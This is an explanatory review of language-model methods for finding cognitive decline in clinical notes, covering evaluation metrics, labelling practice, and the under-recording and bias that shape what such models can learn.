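# Transformer language models that detect cognitive decline from clinical notes: methods, data limits and bias risks

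## Cognitive decline, health records and language models

Clinical notes are the free text that health professionals write in a patient's electronic health record. They sometimes mention failing memory or muddled thinking years before anyone enters a diagnosis. Since 2020, researchers have adapted transformer language models, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT, to find such mentions. They hope clinics can then offer an assessment to patients whose decline would otherwise go unnoticed.

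### From complaint to dementia

Clinicians distinguish three stages of decline. In subjective cognitive decline (SCD), the patient or the family notices that memory or thinking has worsened, but scores on standard tests stay normal. In mild cognitive impairment (MCI), tests show a decline, but the person still lives independently. Dementia begins when the symptoms interfere with daily activities. Its most common cause is Alzheimer's disease, in which the proteins amyloid and tau build up in the brain.

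Many people never progress from one stage to the next. Wang, Amariglio and colleagues (2026) report in *Large Language Model–Based Identification of Subjective Cognitive Decline in Electronic Health Records* that long-term studies link SCD to roughly twice the usual risk of later dementia. But SCD often has other causes, such as sleep apnoea, depression or anxiety. The Alzheimer's Association's *2026 Alzheimer's Disease Facts and Figures* (2026) cites a US telephone survey in which 16.6% of people aged 45 and over reported SCD, more than half of whom had not consulted a health professional. Kim, McConeghy and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring mild cognitive impairment using routinely collected health‐care data* that MCI affects 15% to 20% of older adults, and that the share rises from 6.7% at ages 60 to 64 to 25.2% at 80 to 84.

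Clinicians can identify SCD only from what people say. To go further, they need a test, usually a short one in primary care. In the Mini-Cog, which is scored from 0 to 5, the patient has to remember three words and draw a clock face. The Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA) takes longer and covers more abilities. Wang and colleagues counted 4 or 5 on the Mini-Cog and 26 or more on the MoCA as normal, though researchers still disagree about the MoCA cut-off.

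Short tests make mistakes. In the pooled results of *The diagnostic accuracy of the Mini-Cog screening tool*, the test caught 73% of people with impairment in primary care and correctly cleared 84% of those without. Schooling also affects the result. *Diagnostic accuracy of cognitive screening tools validated for older adults in Iran* describes hospital patients with normal cognition but little education who struggled to draw the clock. A firm diagnosis therefore needs a fuller assessment, which covers several mental abilities and everyday functioning and rules out conditions such as delirium. Specialists usually do these assessments, but there are too few of them to see everyone at risk.

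### Why early recognition matters and how often it fails

Some causes of poor memory are treatable, such as thyroid problems, vitamin deficiencies and the side effects of medicines. If the cause is a progressive disease, an early diagnosis gives the patient time to plan care and finances, and perhaps to join a trial. Early diagnosis also matters for treatment, because lecanemab and donanemab, which clear amyloid from the brain, are approved in the US only for people with mild cognitive impairment (MCI) or mild dementia and confirmed amyloid. The benefit is modest, and the Alzheimer's Association acknowledges that patients may not notice it in the short term. Brain scans show swelling in about 9.5% of people treated with drugs of this type and small bleeds or iron deposits in 17.5%, mostly without symptoms.

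In 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared the first blood tests for Alzheimer's disease, including one that lets primary care doctors rule out the brain changes linked to the disease. Both tests are for people who already have signs or symptoms, so someone must notice these first. Screening all older people could help, but it remains controversial, and some researchers favour a targeted search for those at highest risk. Software that reads clinical notes is one way to do a targeted search.

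How much dementia goes undiagnosed depends on what counts as a diagnosis. In *Undiagnosed dementia and mortality among older adults*, Aliberti, Avelino‐Silva and colleagues (2026) identified people with dementia using cognitive tests, questions about daily functioning and relatives' reports from national surveys in 2015 and 2016. Neither the person nor a relative reported a diagnosis in 45.1% of these cases in the United States and 76.1% in Brazil. These figures probably overstate the gap, because people do not always report a diagnosis they have. In Qian and Chen (2025), *The Undoing of a Diagnosis*, 41% of Americans with a dementia diagnosis in their insurance claims did not mention it when interviewed. England counts diagnoses in doctors' records. According to NHS England's *Primary Care Dementia Data, June 2026* (2026), 66.2% of people aged 65 and over with dementia have a recorded diagnosis,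 which leaves about a third without one.

However, a large study by Mattke, Jun and colleagues (2023), *Expected and diagnosed rates of mild cognitive impairment and dementia*, found about 10% more dementia diagnoses coded in Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, than a survey-based model predicted. This total can hide missed diagnoses, because patients wrongly coded as having dementia offset those whose dementia was not coded. The results also differed sharply between groups, with coded dementia reaching 137% of the expected number in non-Hispanic White patients but only 70% in Black patients.

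The shortfall is much larger for MCI. In the same study, which the drug company Genentech funded, doctors had coded only 7.9% of the expected cases. Couch, Ugoh and colleagues (2025) followed people whose test results fitted MCI and found a code for 10.6% of them (*MCI is underdiagnosed among Medicare beneficiaries in the United States*). Two different methods therefore give similar estimates, with about nine in ten cases never receiving a code.

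### Codes and notes

A health record stores information in coded fields and in notes. Coded fields hold entries from fixed lists, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and test scores. In the ICD-10 classification, for example, the code G31.84 stands for MCI. Notes hold whatever the clinician chose to write, usually under headings such as history, assessment and plan. The text under one heading is a note section, and most of the models classify one section at a time.

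In an invented example, a man sees his doctor about his blood pressure, and the doctor writes, "Daughter says he has twice got lost driving to her house this spring and she now pays his bills; he blames poor sleep." The coded fields for that visit would contain a blood pressure reading, a diagnosis of hypertension and a prescription, but nothing about his memory. The doctor has not omitted a code, since a relative's worry is not a diagnosis and subjective cognitive decline (SCD) has no standard code. The doctor's sentence is a documented cognitive concern, meaning any mention in a note that the patient's memory or thinking may be declining.

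Hong, Magdamo and colleagues (2020), in *Natural Language Processing to Detect Cognitive Concerns in Electronic Health Records*, measured what such sentences add. Expert clinicians read a year of each patient's record and decided whether it showed any cognitive concern. A model that used only diagnosis codes and dementia drugs missed 14 of the 34 test patients with a concern. Six of those 14 had dementia.

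Keyword searches are an imprecise way to find cognitive decline in clinical notes. Wang, Laurentiev and colleagues (2021), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Model for Earlier Detection*, drew 2,000 note sections at random from patients who later received a diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment. Of these, 740 contained at least one word from an expert list, but only 69 documented cognitive decline. The list included "memory", which also occurs in "memory intact", and "function", which also occurs in remarks about kidneys, so software has to take account of the surrounding words.

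### How a transformer processes a note

A program first splits the text into tokens. Common words stay whole, while rarer ones break into pieces, so "forgetfulness" might become "forget", "ful" and "ness". The language model then looks up a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, for each token. At this point, "lost" has the same vector in "got lost driving" as in "lost 5 kg".

Attention separates the two meanings of "lost". From each token's vector, the model computes a query, a key and a value vector. It multiplies the query of "lost" with the key of every token in the passage to get one score per token, then converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one. It uses the weighted average of the value vectors to update the vector for "lost". If "driving" gets a large weight, the updated vector carries information about losing one's way, whereas if "kg" does, it carries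 information about body weight. A transformer is a network with many attention layers and further computation between them, so later layers can combine the results of earlier ones.

Standard attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation. Hong and colleagues therefore chose a variant whose computation grows only in proportion to length, but they still had to split long records into overlapping windows of 4,096 tokens. Dividing notes into sections is another way to handle long text.

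All these computations depend on weights, the millions or billions of numbers that a model learns in training. These are separate from the attention weights, which the model computes afresh for each passage. Pretraining sets the learned weights by having the model predict missing tokens in enormous amounts of unlabelled text. Either some tokens within a passage are hidden or the next token is withheld. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. Nobody needs to label the text, because the missing tokens are the correct answers.

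Researchers then direct the model to a task by fine-tuning or prompting. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights by continuing the training on labelled examples. Hong and colleagues did this with the records of several hundred patients, which clinicians had marked for the presence or absence of a concern. Prompting gives a generative model written instructions, sometimes with a few examples, and leaves its weights unchanged. In their 2026 study, Wang and colleagues instructed models to state whether a passage of up to 300 words mentioned a cognitive concern and to copy out the relevant text. Prompting needs far fewer labelled notes, but researchers still need some human labels to check how often the answers are right.

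### Measuring the errors

Those human labels, or in some studies the patients' diagnoses, form the reference standard. Hong and colleagues compared their fine-tuned model with the experts' verdicts on 77 patients whose records had played no part in training:

| | Experts found a concern | Experts found none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flagged the patient | 27 | 1 | 28 |
| Model did not flag the patient | 7 | 42 | 49 |
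| Total | 34 | 43 | 77 |

Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of true cases that the model flags, here 27 of 34 (79%). Specificity is the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged, here 42 of 43 (98%). Positive predictive value (PPV), or precision, is the share of flags that are true cases, here 27 of 28 (96%). Many authors also report an F1 score, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and PPV, which here is 0.87. PPV depends heavily on prevalence, the share of true cases among those examined, which was 44% in this test set. Where prevalence is lower, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce a lower PPV.

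These figures also depend on a threshold, because a classifier usually gives each patient or section a score and the researchers decide how high a score counts as a flag. Two measures summarise performance across all thresholds. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises PPV across all levels of sensitivity, and guessing gives a value equal to the prevalence.

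AUROC and AUPRC can differ widely when cases are rare. On the 2,000 random sections from 2021, of which 3.5% were positive, a simple model based on word frequencies reached an AUROC of 0.969 but an AUPRC of 0.762. False alarms on 2% of the 1,931 negative sections would barely affect the AUROC, but would add 39 wrong flags to at most 69 correct ones.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters beyond what chance would produce. It equals (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*), where *p* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected if both raters assigned labels at random at their own usual rates. In the table, the model and experts agree on 69 of 77 patients, or 0.90. Chance alone would give 0.52, so kappa is 0.79. In the 2026 study by Wang and colleagues, two annotators also agreed on 90% of 100 passages, but their kappa was only 0.70 because their labels were less evenly split between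 categories, and chance alone would have produced agreement on about two thirds of the passages.

### Three tasks under one name

Researchers use "detecting" cognitive decline to mean three different tasks. The first is finding a concern documented in the notes. The reference standard is a person's reading of the same passage, so a patient whose decline nobody wrote down counts as a correct negative. The second is judging a patient's present stage, which must be based on tests or a clinical assessment. The third is forecasting later disease, which requires following patients for years, including those who stay well.

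The literature does not consistently distinguish detecting recorded cognitive decline from predicting future decline. Kim and colleagues sort published methods into those that look for a recorded diagnosis, those that reconstruct the clinical criteria, and those that estimate the likelihood of "current or future MCI". They place the 2021 study by Wang and colleagues among the predictions, although its annotators only marked whether a section recorded decline. The mistake is understandable because the notes came from the four years before an MCI diagnosis. But every patient in the study later received that diagnosis, so the study cannot show whether the model could distinguish in advance between patients who would develop MCI and those who would stay well.

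Scores depend heavily on the task. On the random sections, the 2021 model identified documented decline with an AUROC of 0.997. Kim and colleagues also list a 2022 study by Penfold and colleagues, which predicted MCI, as defined by test scores, from symptoms mentioned in notes and from social and demographic details. Its model had an AUROC of 0.67 and caught 2% of cases at the chosen threshold. The comparison is rough because the patients differed and Penfold's model was simpler, but even a better model could not have recovered symptoms that nobody had recorded.

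The most convenient reference standard for forecasting cognitive decline is a diagnosis code entered later, but about nine in ten cases of mild cognitive impairment (MCI) never receive one. A model trained on those codes therefore learns to predict who will be diagnosed rather than who will become ill.

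## What gets written in the notes and what does not

Notes also have gaps, and a model can learn from a note only what people noticed, said and typed. If the daughter of the man who got lost driving had stayed at home that day, his memory would have been just as poor, but the note would have contained no sign of it.

### From symptom to sentence

Patients often keep memory problems to themselves. Hill, Bratlee-Whitaker and colleagues (2023), in *Patient-provider communication about cognition and the role of memory concerns*, surveyed 409 Americans aged 65 and over, chosen so that about two thirds felt their memory was getting worse. Only 16.6% had ever discussed their memory or thinking with a doctor. Most of those who said they never would do so saw no problem, thought it too slight or put it down to normal ageing. People who worried about their failing memory were more likely than the others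 to avoid the subject for fear of losing their independence. Earlier research links this kind of worry to a higher risk of later impairment, so some of the patients a model most needs to find are among the least willing to tell a doctor.

Groups also differ in how often they discuss memory difficulties with a health professional. Blasco and Flatt (2025), in *Discussion With Providers of Memory Difficulties Among Adults 45+*, analysed answers from 14,254 people in a 2023 US telephone survey. Among those with memory difficulties, 45% of women and 38% of men had discussed them with a health professional, as had 44% of insured people and 25% of uninsured people. The share was 30% among Asian American, 44% among White and 49% among Hispanic respondents. People with less education were less likely to have had this discussion, but people with lower incomes were more likely.

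Clinicians could encourage patients to talk about memory problems by asking. In the US survey by Hill and colleagues, people who worried about their memory were more likely than others to say they would talk if the clinician began the conversation. But 60.9% of all respondents said their usual clinician had never offered a cognitive test, and 41.6% said the clinician had never brought the subject up. *Prevalence of subjective cognitive decline and its association with physical health problems*, a community survey in South India, found that close to half of the older people with normal test scores had memory complaints, yet none of the participants had ever had a cognitive screening test.

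Doctors may not record a cognitive complaint even when a patient raises it, because they have little reason to write down a problem they think is trivial. In the American survey, about a third of the 68 people who had discussed their cognition with a clinician said the clinician called the problem normal or dismissed it.

A model can detect early signs of decline only if they are in a record it can read. An American who sees a family doctor in one hospital group and a neurologist in another may have two separate records. In England, a general practice record follows the patient for life, but even there the early signs are often missing. *Early presentations of dementia in a diverse population* (Zabihi, Bestwick and colleagues, 2025) examined the coded records of 4,137 people with dementia in East London. Only 54.7% had a code for memory difficulties in the ten years before diagnosis, and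 most of these first received it in the last two years. The researchers had no access to free text, so some of the other patients may have had a memory complaint in their notes.

### What the notes of 15,750 people contained

In their 2026 study, Wang and colleagues measured how often such concerns were recorded in the notes of Mass General Brigham, a large hospital group in Massachusetts. They selected people aged 65 and over whose first recorded cognitive test, between January 2019 and April 2024, was normal, and excluded anyone whose codes or notes already showed cognitive impairment. This left 15,750 people. Because all of them had normal scores, the researchers presumed that a concern documented in the year before the test meant subjective cognitive decline (SCD).

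These patients had 605,177 notes from that year. Running a commercial model on all of them would have been expensive, so the researchers used two models in sequence. Med42-v2-8B, a small open model fine-tuned on clinical data, screened every passage with a prompt designed to flag anything that might be a concern. It missed little, but it raised many false alarms and sometimes reported concerns that were not in the text. Stricter prompts produced fewer false alarms but more misses. The researchers kept the lenient prompt and sent only the flagged passages to GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, for confirmation.

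When the pipeline was checked against human readers on 500 passages, Med42 alone had a sensitivity of 97.8% and a positive predictive value (PPV) of 64.7%, so about one flag in three was wrong. Adding GPT-4o to confirm the flags raised PPV to 93.5% and lowered sensitivity only to 95.7%. Most of the remaining false alarms came from ambiguous remarks, often about delirium or another acute illness. The missed passages were typically indirect, such as a mention of a "memory unit", or depended on local abbreviations.

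The PPV should hold for the whole collection, but sensitivity could be well below 95.7%. Concerns are so rare that a random sample of 500 passages would have contained very few, so the researchers included extra passages that Med42 had flagged. This does not distort the PPV, because GPT-4o classifies only flagged passages and the researchers drew the flagged passages in the sample at random. However, two of the sampled passages that Med42 had discarded turned out to contain a concern, a rate above 0.4% because there were fewer than 500 of them. Med42 discarded passages from well over half a million notes, so at that rate it would have missed more than 2,000 concerns, while the whole pipeline found concerns in 7,394 notes. This estimate is uncertain, because two cases are too few to fix the rate and the pipeline may still identify a patient through another passage.

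In total, 2,175 people (13.8%) had at least one documented concern, and these concerns appeared in 1.2% of the notes. In Eugene (2025), *Prevalence of Subjective Cognitive Decline by Social Determinants of Health*, 11.1% of adults aged 45 and over in 15 US states reported subjective cognitive decline when asked by telephone. The overall share alone therefore does not prove that doctors record too little, and the differences between patients are more informative.

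### Who has a concern on record

Wang and colleagues compared groups using odds ratios. The odds of a documented concern are the share of people with one divided by the share without one, and an odds ratio above 1 means the first group has higher odds than the second. The adjusted ratios below compare people who are alike in age, number of notes, illnesses, medicines and other measured characteristics. The 95% interval is the range of values reasonably compatible with the data.

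| Group | With a concern | Comparison group | With a concern | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson disease | 48.9% | No Parkinson disease | 13.5% | 5.29 (3.60–7.77) |
| Traumatic brain injury | 54.6% | No such injury | 13.4% | 4.63 (3.15–6.81) |
| Stroke or mini-stroke | 42.0% | Neither | 12.6% | 3.46 (2.86–4.18) |
| Depression | 24.2% | No depression | 11.2% | 1.54 (1.36–1.75) |
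| Commercial insurance | 16.0% | Medicare | 13.2% | 1.35 (1.19–1.53) |
| Most deprived neighbourhoods | 10.9% | Least deprived | 14.6% | 0.79 (0.66–0.95) |
| Raised blood fats | 13.2% | Normal blood fats | 16.7% | 0.59 (0.51–0.67) |

Neurological disease has by far the strongest association. Parkinson disease and stroke can impair thinking, and doctors who treat them know to ask about it, so the ratios reflect both more illness and closer attention. The low figure for raised blood fats is harder to explain by illness. The researchers suggest that consultations about metabolic disease may leave little time to discuss memory, though they advise caution.

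Patients with a documented concern also had more notes (a median of 54 in the year, against 22 for the others) and more visits (15 against 8). More notes give a concern more chances to appear, and a concern leads to further visits and notes. All the adjusted ratios account for the number of notes. This may overcorrect the neighbourhood comparison, because if people in deprived areas have fewer notes as a result of getting less care, the adjustment removes part of the difference that matters. The unadjusted odds ratio for the most deprived neighbourhoods was 0.71.

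Concerns and care affect each other, including in the choice of test. Among people who took the MoCA, the longer test, 63% had a documented concern, compared with 10% of those who took the brief Mini-Cog. Doctors probably use the Mini-Cog for routine checks and choose a longer test when someone has raised a concern.

The researchers found no significant difference by race, but their data had little power to detect one, since 95.5% of the 15,750 people were White and only 191 were Black. Their test also compared White patients with all others combined, which hides a contrast between Black and Asian patients. A concern appeared in the notes of 38 of the 191 Black patients (20%) and 18 of the 174 Asian patients (10%), compared with 14% of White patients. The Black and Asian groups are small and the rates are not adjusted for illness, so they do not establish a difference in either direction.

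### Less illness or less recording

Studies that question or test people directly make it unlikely that people in deprived neighbourhoods have fewer documented concerns because they have fewer memory problems. In Eugene's 15-state survey, 27.4% of adults with insecure housing reported SCD, compared with 9.5% of those with secure housing. Among adults who lacked transport, 32.6% reported it. In *Neighborhood Deprivation, Subjective and Objective Cognitive Impairment*, Sun, Yeh and colleagues (2025) tested 596 Chicago adults aged 35 to 64. People in the most deprived third of neighbourhoods had three times the odds of a low MoCA score as those in the least deprived third, even after adjustment for education. But they were not significantly more likely to report a concern (odds ratio 1.2, interval 0.7 to 2.0). If this holds at older ages, poorer areas have more impairment without a matching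 increase in complaints, even before any doctor is involved.

Another possible explanation is that the 2026 study kept only people with normal scores. Patients in deprived areas may seek help later, when they already score below the cut-off, in which case the study would have excluded those who had complained. The cut-offs were also not adjusted for schooling, so the study may have excluded some people with normal cognition but little education. Evidence from Brazil suggests that the restriction to normal scores does not fully explain the pattern. Lopes, Bertuccio and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Cognitive Decline in Brazilian Adults*, also excluded people with a poor test result, using cut-offs adjusted for schooling, and then analysed what 6,631 people in a national sample said about their own memory. They classed 19.7% as having SCD. The odds of SCD were 2.79 times as high among the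 least educated as among the most educated, and 1.58 times as high among people on low incomes as among the better off. This is the reverse of the pattern in the Massachusetts notes.

The most direct evidence on recording comes from the same hospitals, where Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking the timeline*, studied 10,119 people who received a first dementia diagnosis in 2018 or 2019. They searched codes and notes for any earlier sign of cognitive decline and found none for 2,890 people (28.6%), who came from more deprived areas than the rest. Among patients with an earlier sign, the first appeared on average 3.7 years before diagnosis, but closer to diagnosis for people in highly deprived neighbourhoods and those on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Differences in who develops dementia cannot explain this, since everyone in the study had dementia.

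The lack of an earlier sign in some patients' notes could partly reflect where they had received care before. Schooling was missing from the records of 39.2% of these patients, compared with 20.3% of the others, which suggests that hospital staff were less familiar with many of them. A model cannot find a complaint recorded only in another hospital's files, so the effect is the same as if nobody had written it down.

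Studies of diagnosis suggest the same pattern, although the notes of a patient without a diagnosis may still mention signs of impairment. *Prevalence of Unrecognized Cognitive Impairment in Federally Qualified Health Centers* (Kulshreshtha, Parker and colleagues, 2024) reports full assessments of 204 older patients at Indianapolis clinics that mainly serve people on low incomes. None had a coded diagnosis of impairment, yet 62.3% had mild cognitive impairment (MCI) and 12.3% had dementia. Only about a quarter of the 844 people invited completed the study, so people who were already worried may be over-represented.

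Qian, Li and Chen (2026), in *Associations of Individual- and Neighborhood-Level Factors with Racial and Ethnic Disparities*, followed 3,429 Americans whom a national survey had classified as having dementia. A diagnosis appeared in insurance claims at about the right time for 55.7% of White, 49.1% of Black and 46.1% of Hispanic people. Differences in education accounted for about half of the Black–White gap and over 60% of the Hispanic–White gap.

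Memory problems are not always recorded less often for patients from minority ethnic groups. In East London, Zabihi and colleagues found that 62.5% of South Asian patients with dementia had a code for memory difficulties before their diagnosis, against 54.9% of White patients. They suspect that some people from minority groups do report memory loss, but that doctors are slower to recognise dementia as the cause. This would fit a British review, *Research on dementia and inequalities in care and support*, in which people from some minority ethnic groups are diagnosed at a later stage of the disease.

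Under-recording is therefore the more likely explanation for the neighbourhood difference in Massachusetts, though the data cannot show whether patients do not mention their concerns, doctors do not ask or concerns are not written down. A note without a concern is weaker evidence of good cognition for a patient from a poor area. Even a model that read the notes without error would miss more cases there, and unequal error rates could add to the difference.

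### Copied and template text

Notes also contain text repeated from earlier in the patient's record. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, examined 104 million notes from the University of Pennsylvania's hospitals and clinics. They counted a word as duplicated if it belonged to a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record. They found that 50.1% of the text was duplicated, and the share rose from 33.0% in notes from 2015 to 54.2% in those from 2020. The share was higher in longer records, where it approached 60%. The researchers regard copying as a sensible response to record systems that require a new document for every visit, but it also spreads errors through a record until nobody can correct every copy.

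Copied text can mislead a model. A remark about forgetfulness pasted into twenty notes looks like a persistent complaint, and because each copy carries the date of the new note, a worry from three years ago can seem to belong to the past year. In the 2026 study, the 7,394 notes with a concern came from 2,175 people, an average of 3.4 notes each, and some of these may be copies of one observation. Copying can also make an old normal finding look current, as when a doctor pastes in last year's "memory intact" without checking the patient's memory again.

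*Detecting clinically relevant new information in clinical notes across specialties and settings* highlights the physical examination and the review of systems as the parts of a note where this matters most. The review of systems is a list of symptoms, organised by part of the body, that the clinician is supposed to ask about. Many record systems also let clinicians insert a ready-made normal version of both parts and edit the exceptions.

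*Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019) compared physicians' notes with what happened in the room. Observers followed nine emergency physicians in training through 180 patient encounters. They could corroborate only 38.5% of the symptom groups documented in the review of systems and 53.2% of the body systems documented as examined. Observers can miss things, and emergency departments are unusually hurried, but the result is a reason to give little weight to a routine "denies memory loss".

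Some researchers treat the style of the notes as a symptom. In *Explainable Patient-Level Cognitive Impairment Screening via Temporal, Semantic, and Psycholinguistic Multimodal AI*, Fatima, Torres Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained a model on intensive-care notes to sort patients into normal cognition, MCI and Alzheimer's disease. Its inputs included range of vocabulary, grammatical complexity and pronoun use, and the researchers interpret changes in these as markers of the patient's decline. Such changes do occur in the speech of people with Alzheimer's disease, but doctors and nurses wrote these notes, and a narrower vocabulary may mean only that the writer was short of time. The researchers acknowledge that the notes may reflect clinicians' perceptions and the severity of the illness, yet they present the method as a route to early screening.

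The study reports 99.999% accuracy on held-out patients from the first of its two datasets. This cannot be the share of patients the model classified correctly, because 15% of 4,500 patients is 675, and a single mistake among them would have lowered accuracy to 99.85%.

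## Turning notes into labelled training data

A model learns to recognise cognitive decline in notes from examples that people have labelled. The labellers' choices determine what the model is trained to detect and how researchers score it. The most reused examples in this field come from the 2021 study by Wang and colleagues at Mass General Brigham. Du, Novoa-Laurentiev and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on them in *Enhancing early detection of cognitive decline in the elderly*, and Guan, Novoa-Laurentiev and Zhou (2025) used them to fine-tune a transformer model in *CD-Tron*.

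### From patients to note sections

For the 2021 study, researchers identified patients aged 50 and over whose first diagnosis code for mild cognitive impairment (MCI) dated from 2019, and collected their notes from the preceding four years. Selecting patients by code finds people whose earlier notes probably mention decline, which greatly reduces searching. It also limits the collection to people a doctor eventually diagnosed, a small minority of those with MCI. The researchers did not confirm the codes with further testing, and they expected the group to include some people who would never develop dementia and others who already had it.

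A program then split each note into sections and gave each section a standard heading. Whole notes vary greatly in length and contain much that has nothing to do with cognition, so a model would need many more labelled examples to learn from them. But a model reading one section cannot see the rest of the note. The history might mention confusion, for example, while the urinary infection that explains it appears only in the assessment.

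### What counted as decline

Annotators marked a section as positive if it recorded a cognitive concern, a symptom such as memory loss, a diagnosis, a cognitive test or a treatment such as cognitive-linguistic therapy. A normal test result counted if the note also recorded a concern. The definition covers every stage from subjective cognitive decline to dementia, so a wife's remark about forgetfulness and an established diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease get the same label.

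The researchers wanted to identify decline that was likely to progress, so annotators marked a section as negative if the patient's thinking had improved, if the problem was temporary (such as forgetfulness while taking codeine), or if it followed soon after surgery, an injury or a stroke. Vague or uncertain signs also counted as negative. Annotators had to judge the cause and likely course of a problem, often from a few lines of text.

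Guan and colleagues reproduce one section from the test data that shows how difficult labelling can be. A woman is taking the cancer drug ibrutinib, and she and her husband worry that her memory, anxiety and depression have worsened on it. Her doctors offer to pause the drug to see whether that helps, but she declines and asks for depression treatment instead.

In one section of a clinical note, a patient and their partner report that the patient's memory is getting worse, which would normally make the label positive. But they blame a medicine, and the labelling rules treat memory problems caused by medicines as temporary and therefore negative. The patient never stopped the drug, so the cause is unconfirmed, but the rules also label uncertain cases negative. The model trained by Guan and colleagues flagged the section. They count this as a false positive on the grounds that the medicine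 caused the problem, although the note records only a suspicion. A clinic looking for patients who might need a memory test could reasonably want this flag.

Other researchers at the same hospital group defined impairment differently. In *Using Deep Learning to Identify Patients with Cognitive Impairment*, Tyagi, Magdamo and colleagues (2021) sorted passages into impairment, no impairment and no information about cognition, and did not count a concern raised by the patient or family as impairment. The daughter's report that her father had got lost while driving would probably be positive under the first definition but not under the second. Scores from the two studies therefore measure performance on different tasks.

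### Finding enough positive sections

Only 3.5% of randomly chosen sections documented decline. A random sample of 4,950 sections would have contained about 170 positives, which is few for teaching a model the many ways clinicians describe failing memory. Wang and colleagues therefore kept only sections that contained at least one term from a list of 36 words and word stems, and spread the sample across patients and types of section. They built the list with software that groups related words, then added terms that experts suggested. They used this filtered sample, data set I, for training and an unfiltered random sample, data set II, for testing.

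| | Data set I | Data set II |
|---|---|---|
| Sections | 4,950 | 2,000 |
| Patients | 1,969 | 1,161 |
| Average length in characters | 849 | 463 |
| Sections with a keyword | 4,950 (100%) | 740 (37%) |
| Positive sections | 1,453 (29.4%) | 69 (3.5%) |

The two sets share many patients, which affects how far the test scores can be trusted. To collect 1,453 positives by random sampling, the annotators would have needed to read about 42,000 sections. The keywords account for only part of the reduction in reading, since just 9.3% of the sections with a keyword in data set II were positive. The rest of the rise in the share of positives, to 29.4%, presumably comes from spreading the sample, which gave more weight to patients with few notes and to less common section types.

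The filter also removes any description of decline that contains none of the listed words, so the model never trains on it. This is rare because the list is broad. All 69 positives in data set II contained a keyword, so the true share of positives that do is probably at least 95%. But some may have matched by chance. The sentence about the man who got lost driving contains neither "drive" nor "loss", and would pass the filter only because he blamed poor sleep and "sleep" is on the list.

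### How reliable the labels are

Three of the researchers labelled the sections after two experts trained them. They first labelled 150 sections separately and discussed their disagreements with the experts. On another 50 sections they reached good agreement, with a Fleiss kappa (an extension of Cohen's kappa to more than two raters) of 0.83. A single annotator then labelled each of the remaining 4,750 sections and referred doubtful cases to the experts.

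Annotators who agree well can still make many errors. If about 30% of the 50 sections were positive, as in data set I overall, a kappa of 0.83 means that any two annotators agreed on about 93% of them. When two people disagree about a yes-or-no label, one of them must be wrong, so the annotators on average mislabelled at least 3.5% of sections. At that rate, the 4,750 sections would contain around 170 wrong labels, minus those the experts corrected. This estimate is rough, because kappa would have been about 0.03 lower if the annotators had disagreed on one more of the 50 sections.

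Guan and colleagues instead report that three annotators independently labelled every section and settled disagreements by consensus, which would have removed many of these errors. But Du and colleagues, who used the same data, repeat the original account of single annotation. The original account is more likely to be right because it comes from the study that created the labels and gives the number of sections at each step.

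Labelling errors matter most in data set II, where positives are rare. If an annotator missed one positive or wrongly added one, a model's measured sensitivity could change by more than a percentage point.

### What the first model learned

Wang and colleagues trained a non-transformer neural network that their group had built to find allergic reactions in hospital safety reports. Each word started with a fixed vector learned from 3.7 million notes. One part of the network handled variations in word form, a second processed the words in sequence to capture context, and an attention layer gave some words more weight than others.

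The researchers compared it with four simpler models that used only the words in a section and their frequency, not their order, and gave rarer words more weight. They trained all the models on data set I, and the table gives the results on data set II.

| Model | AUROC | AUPRC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.954 | 0.723 (0.618–0.822) |
| Logistic regression | 0.969 | 0.762 (0.656–0.849) |
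| Random forest | 0.985 | 0.830 (0.746–0.898) |
| XGBoost | 0.988 | 0.898 (0.830–0.957) |
| Neural network | 0.997 | 0.929 (0.870–0.969) |

With a threshold of 0.5, the network found 64 of the 69 positives in data set II (sensitivity 0.928) and produced 19 false positives, for a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.771. The keyword list alone produced 671 false positives.

The network's AUROC was higher on data set II than on data set I (0.997 against 0.971), but its PPV was lower (0.771 against 0.848). Both differences come from how the data sets were sampled. Most sections in data set II contain no keyword, so a model can easily rank them below the positives, which raises the AUROC. Positives are also rarer in data set II, which lowers the PPV.

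The network only slightly outperformed XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. When Du and colleagues reran both on 1,996 of these sections, the network made 23 errors and XGBoost made 22. Most descriptions of decline evidently contain characteristic words that even a model that ignores grammar can detect.

Many of the network's remaining errors came from a poor grasp of language. It missed misspelled words such as "impaiment", and it raised false alarms over negated symptoms, relatives with dementia and discharge instructions that listed confusion as something to watch for. Wang and colleagues suggested that more training data or a transformer such as BERT might help.

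### Labels from diagnosis codes

Labelling notes by hand is slow. Data set I alone contains about 4.2 million characters, or roughly 700,000 words. Diagnosis codes require almost no labelling work by comparison and exist for millions of patients.

When a diagnosis code is present, the notes usually support it. In *Recombinant zoster vaccine is associated with a reduced risk of dementia*, a 2026 study of a shingles vaccine, a review of patient records confirmed 94 of 100 dementia codes and 98 of 100 MCI codes. But the same doctor may have written both the code and the notes, so their agreement does not show that a full assessment would have confirmed the diagnosis.

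The greater problem is that many impaired patients have no code. Kistler, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *An Electronic Health Record Algorithm's Performance to Identify Cognitive Impairment*, checked an algorithm based on 114 codes and dementia drugs against a review of 525 older patients' records in North Carolina. The algorithm identified 27 of the 45 patients with documented impairment (60%) and wrongly flagged nine others.

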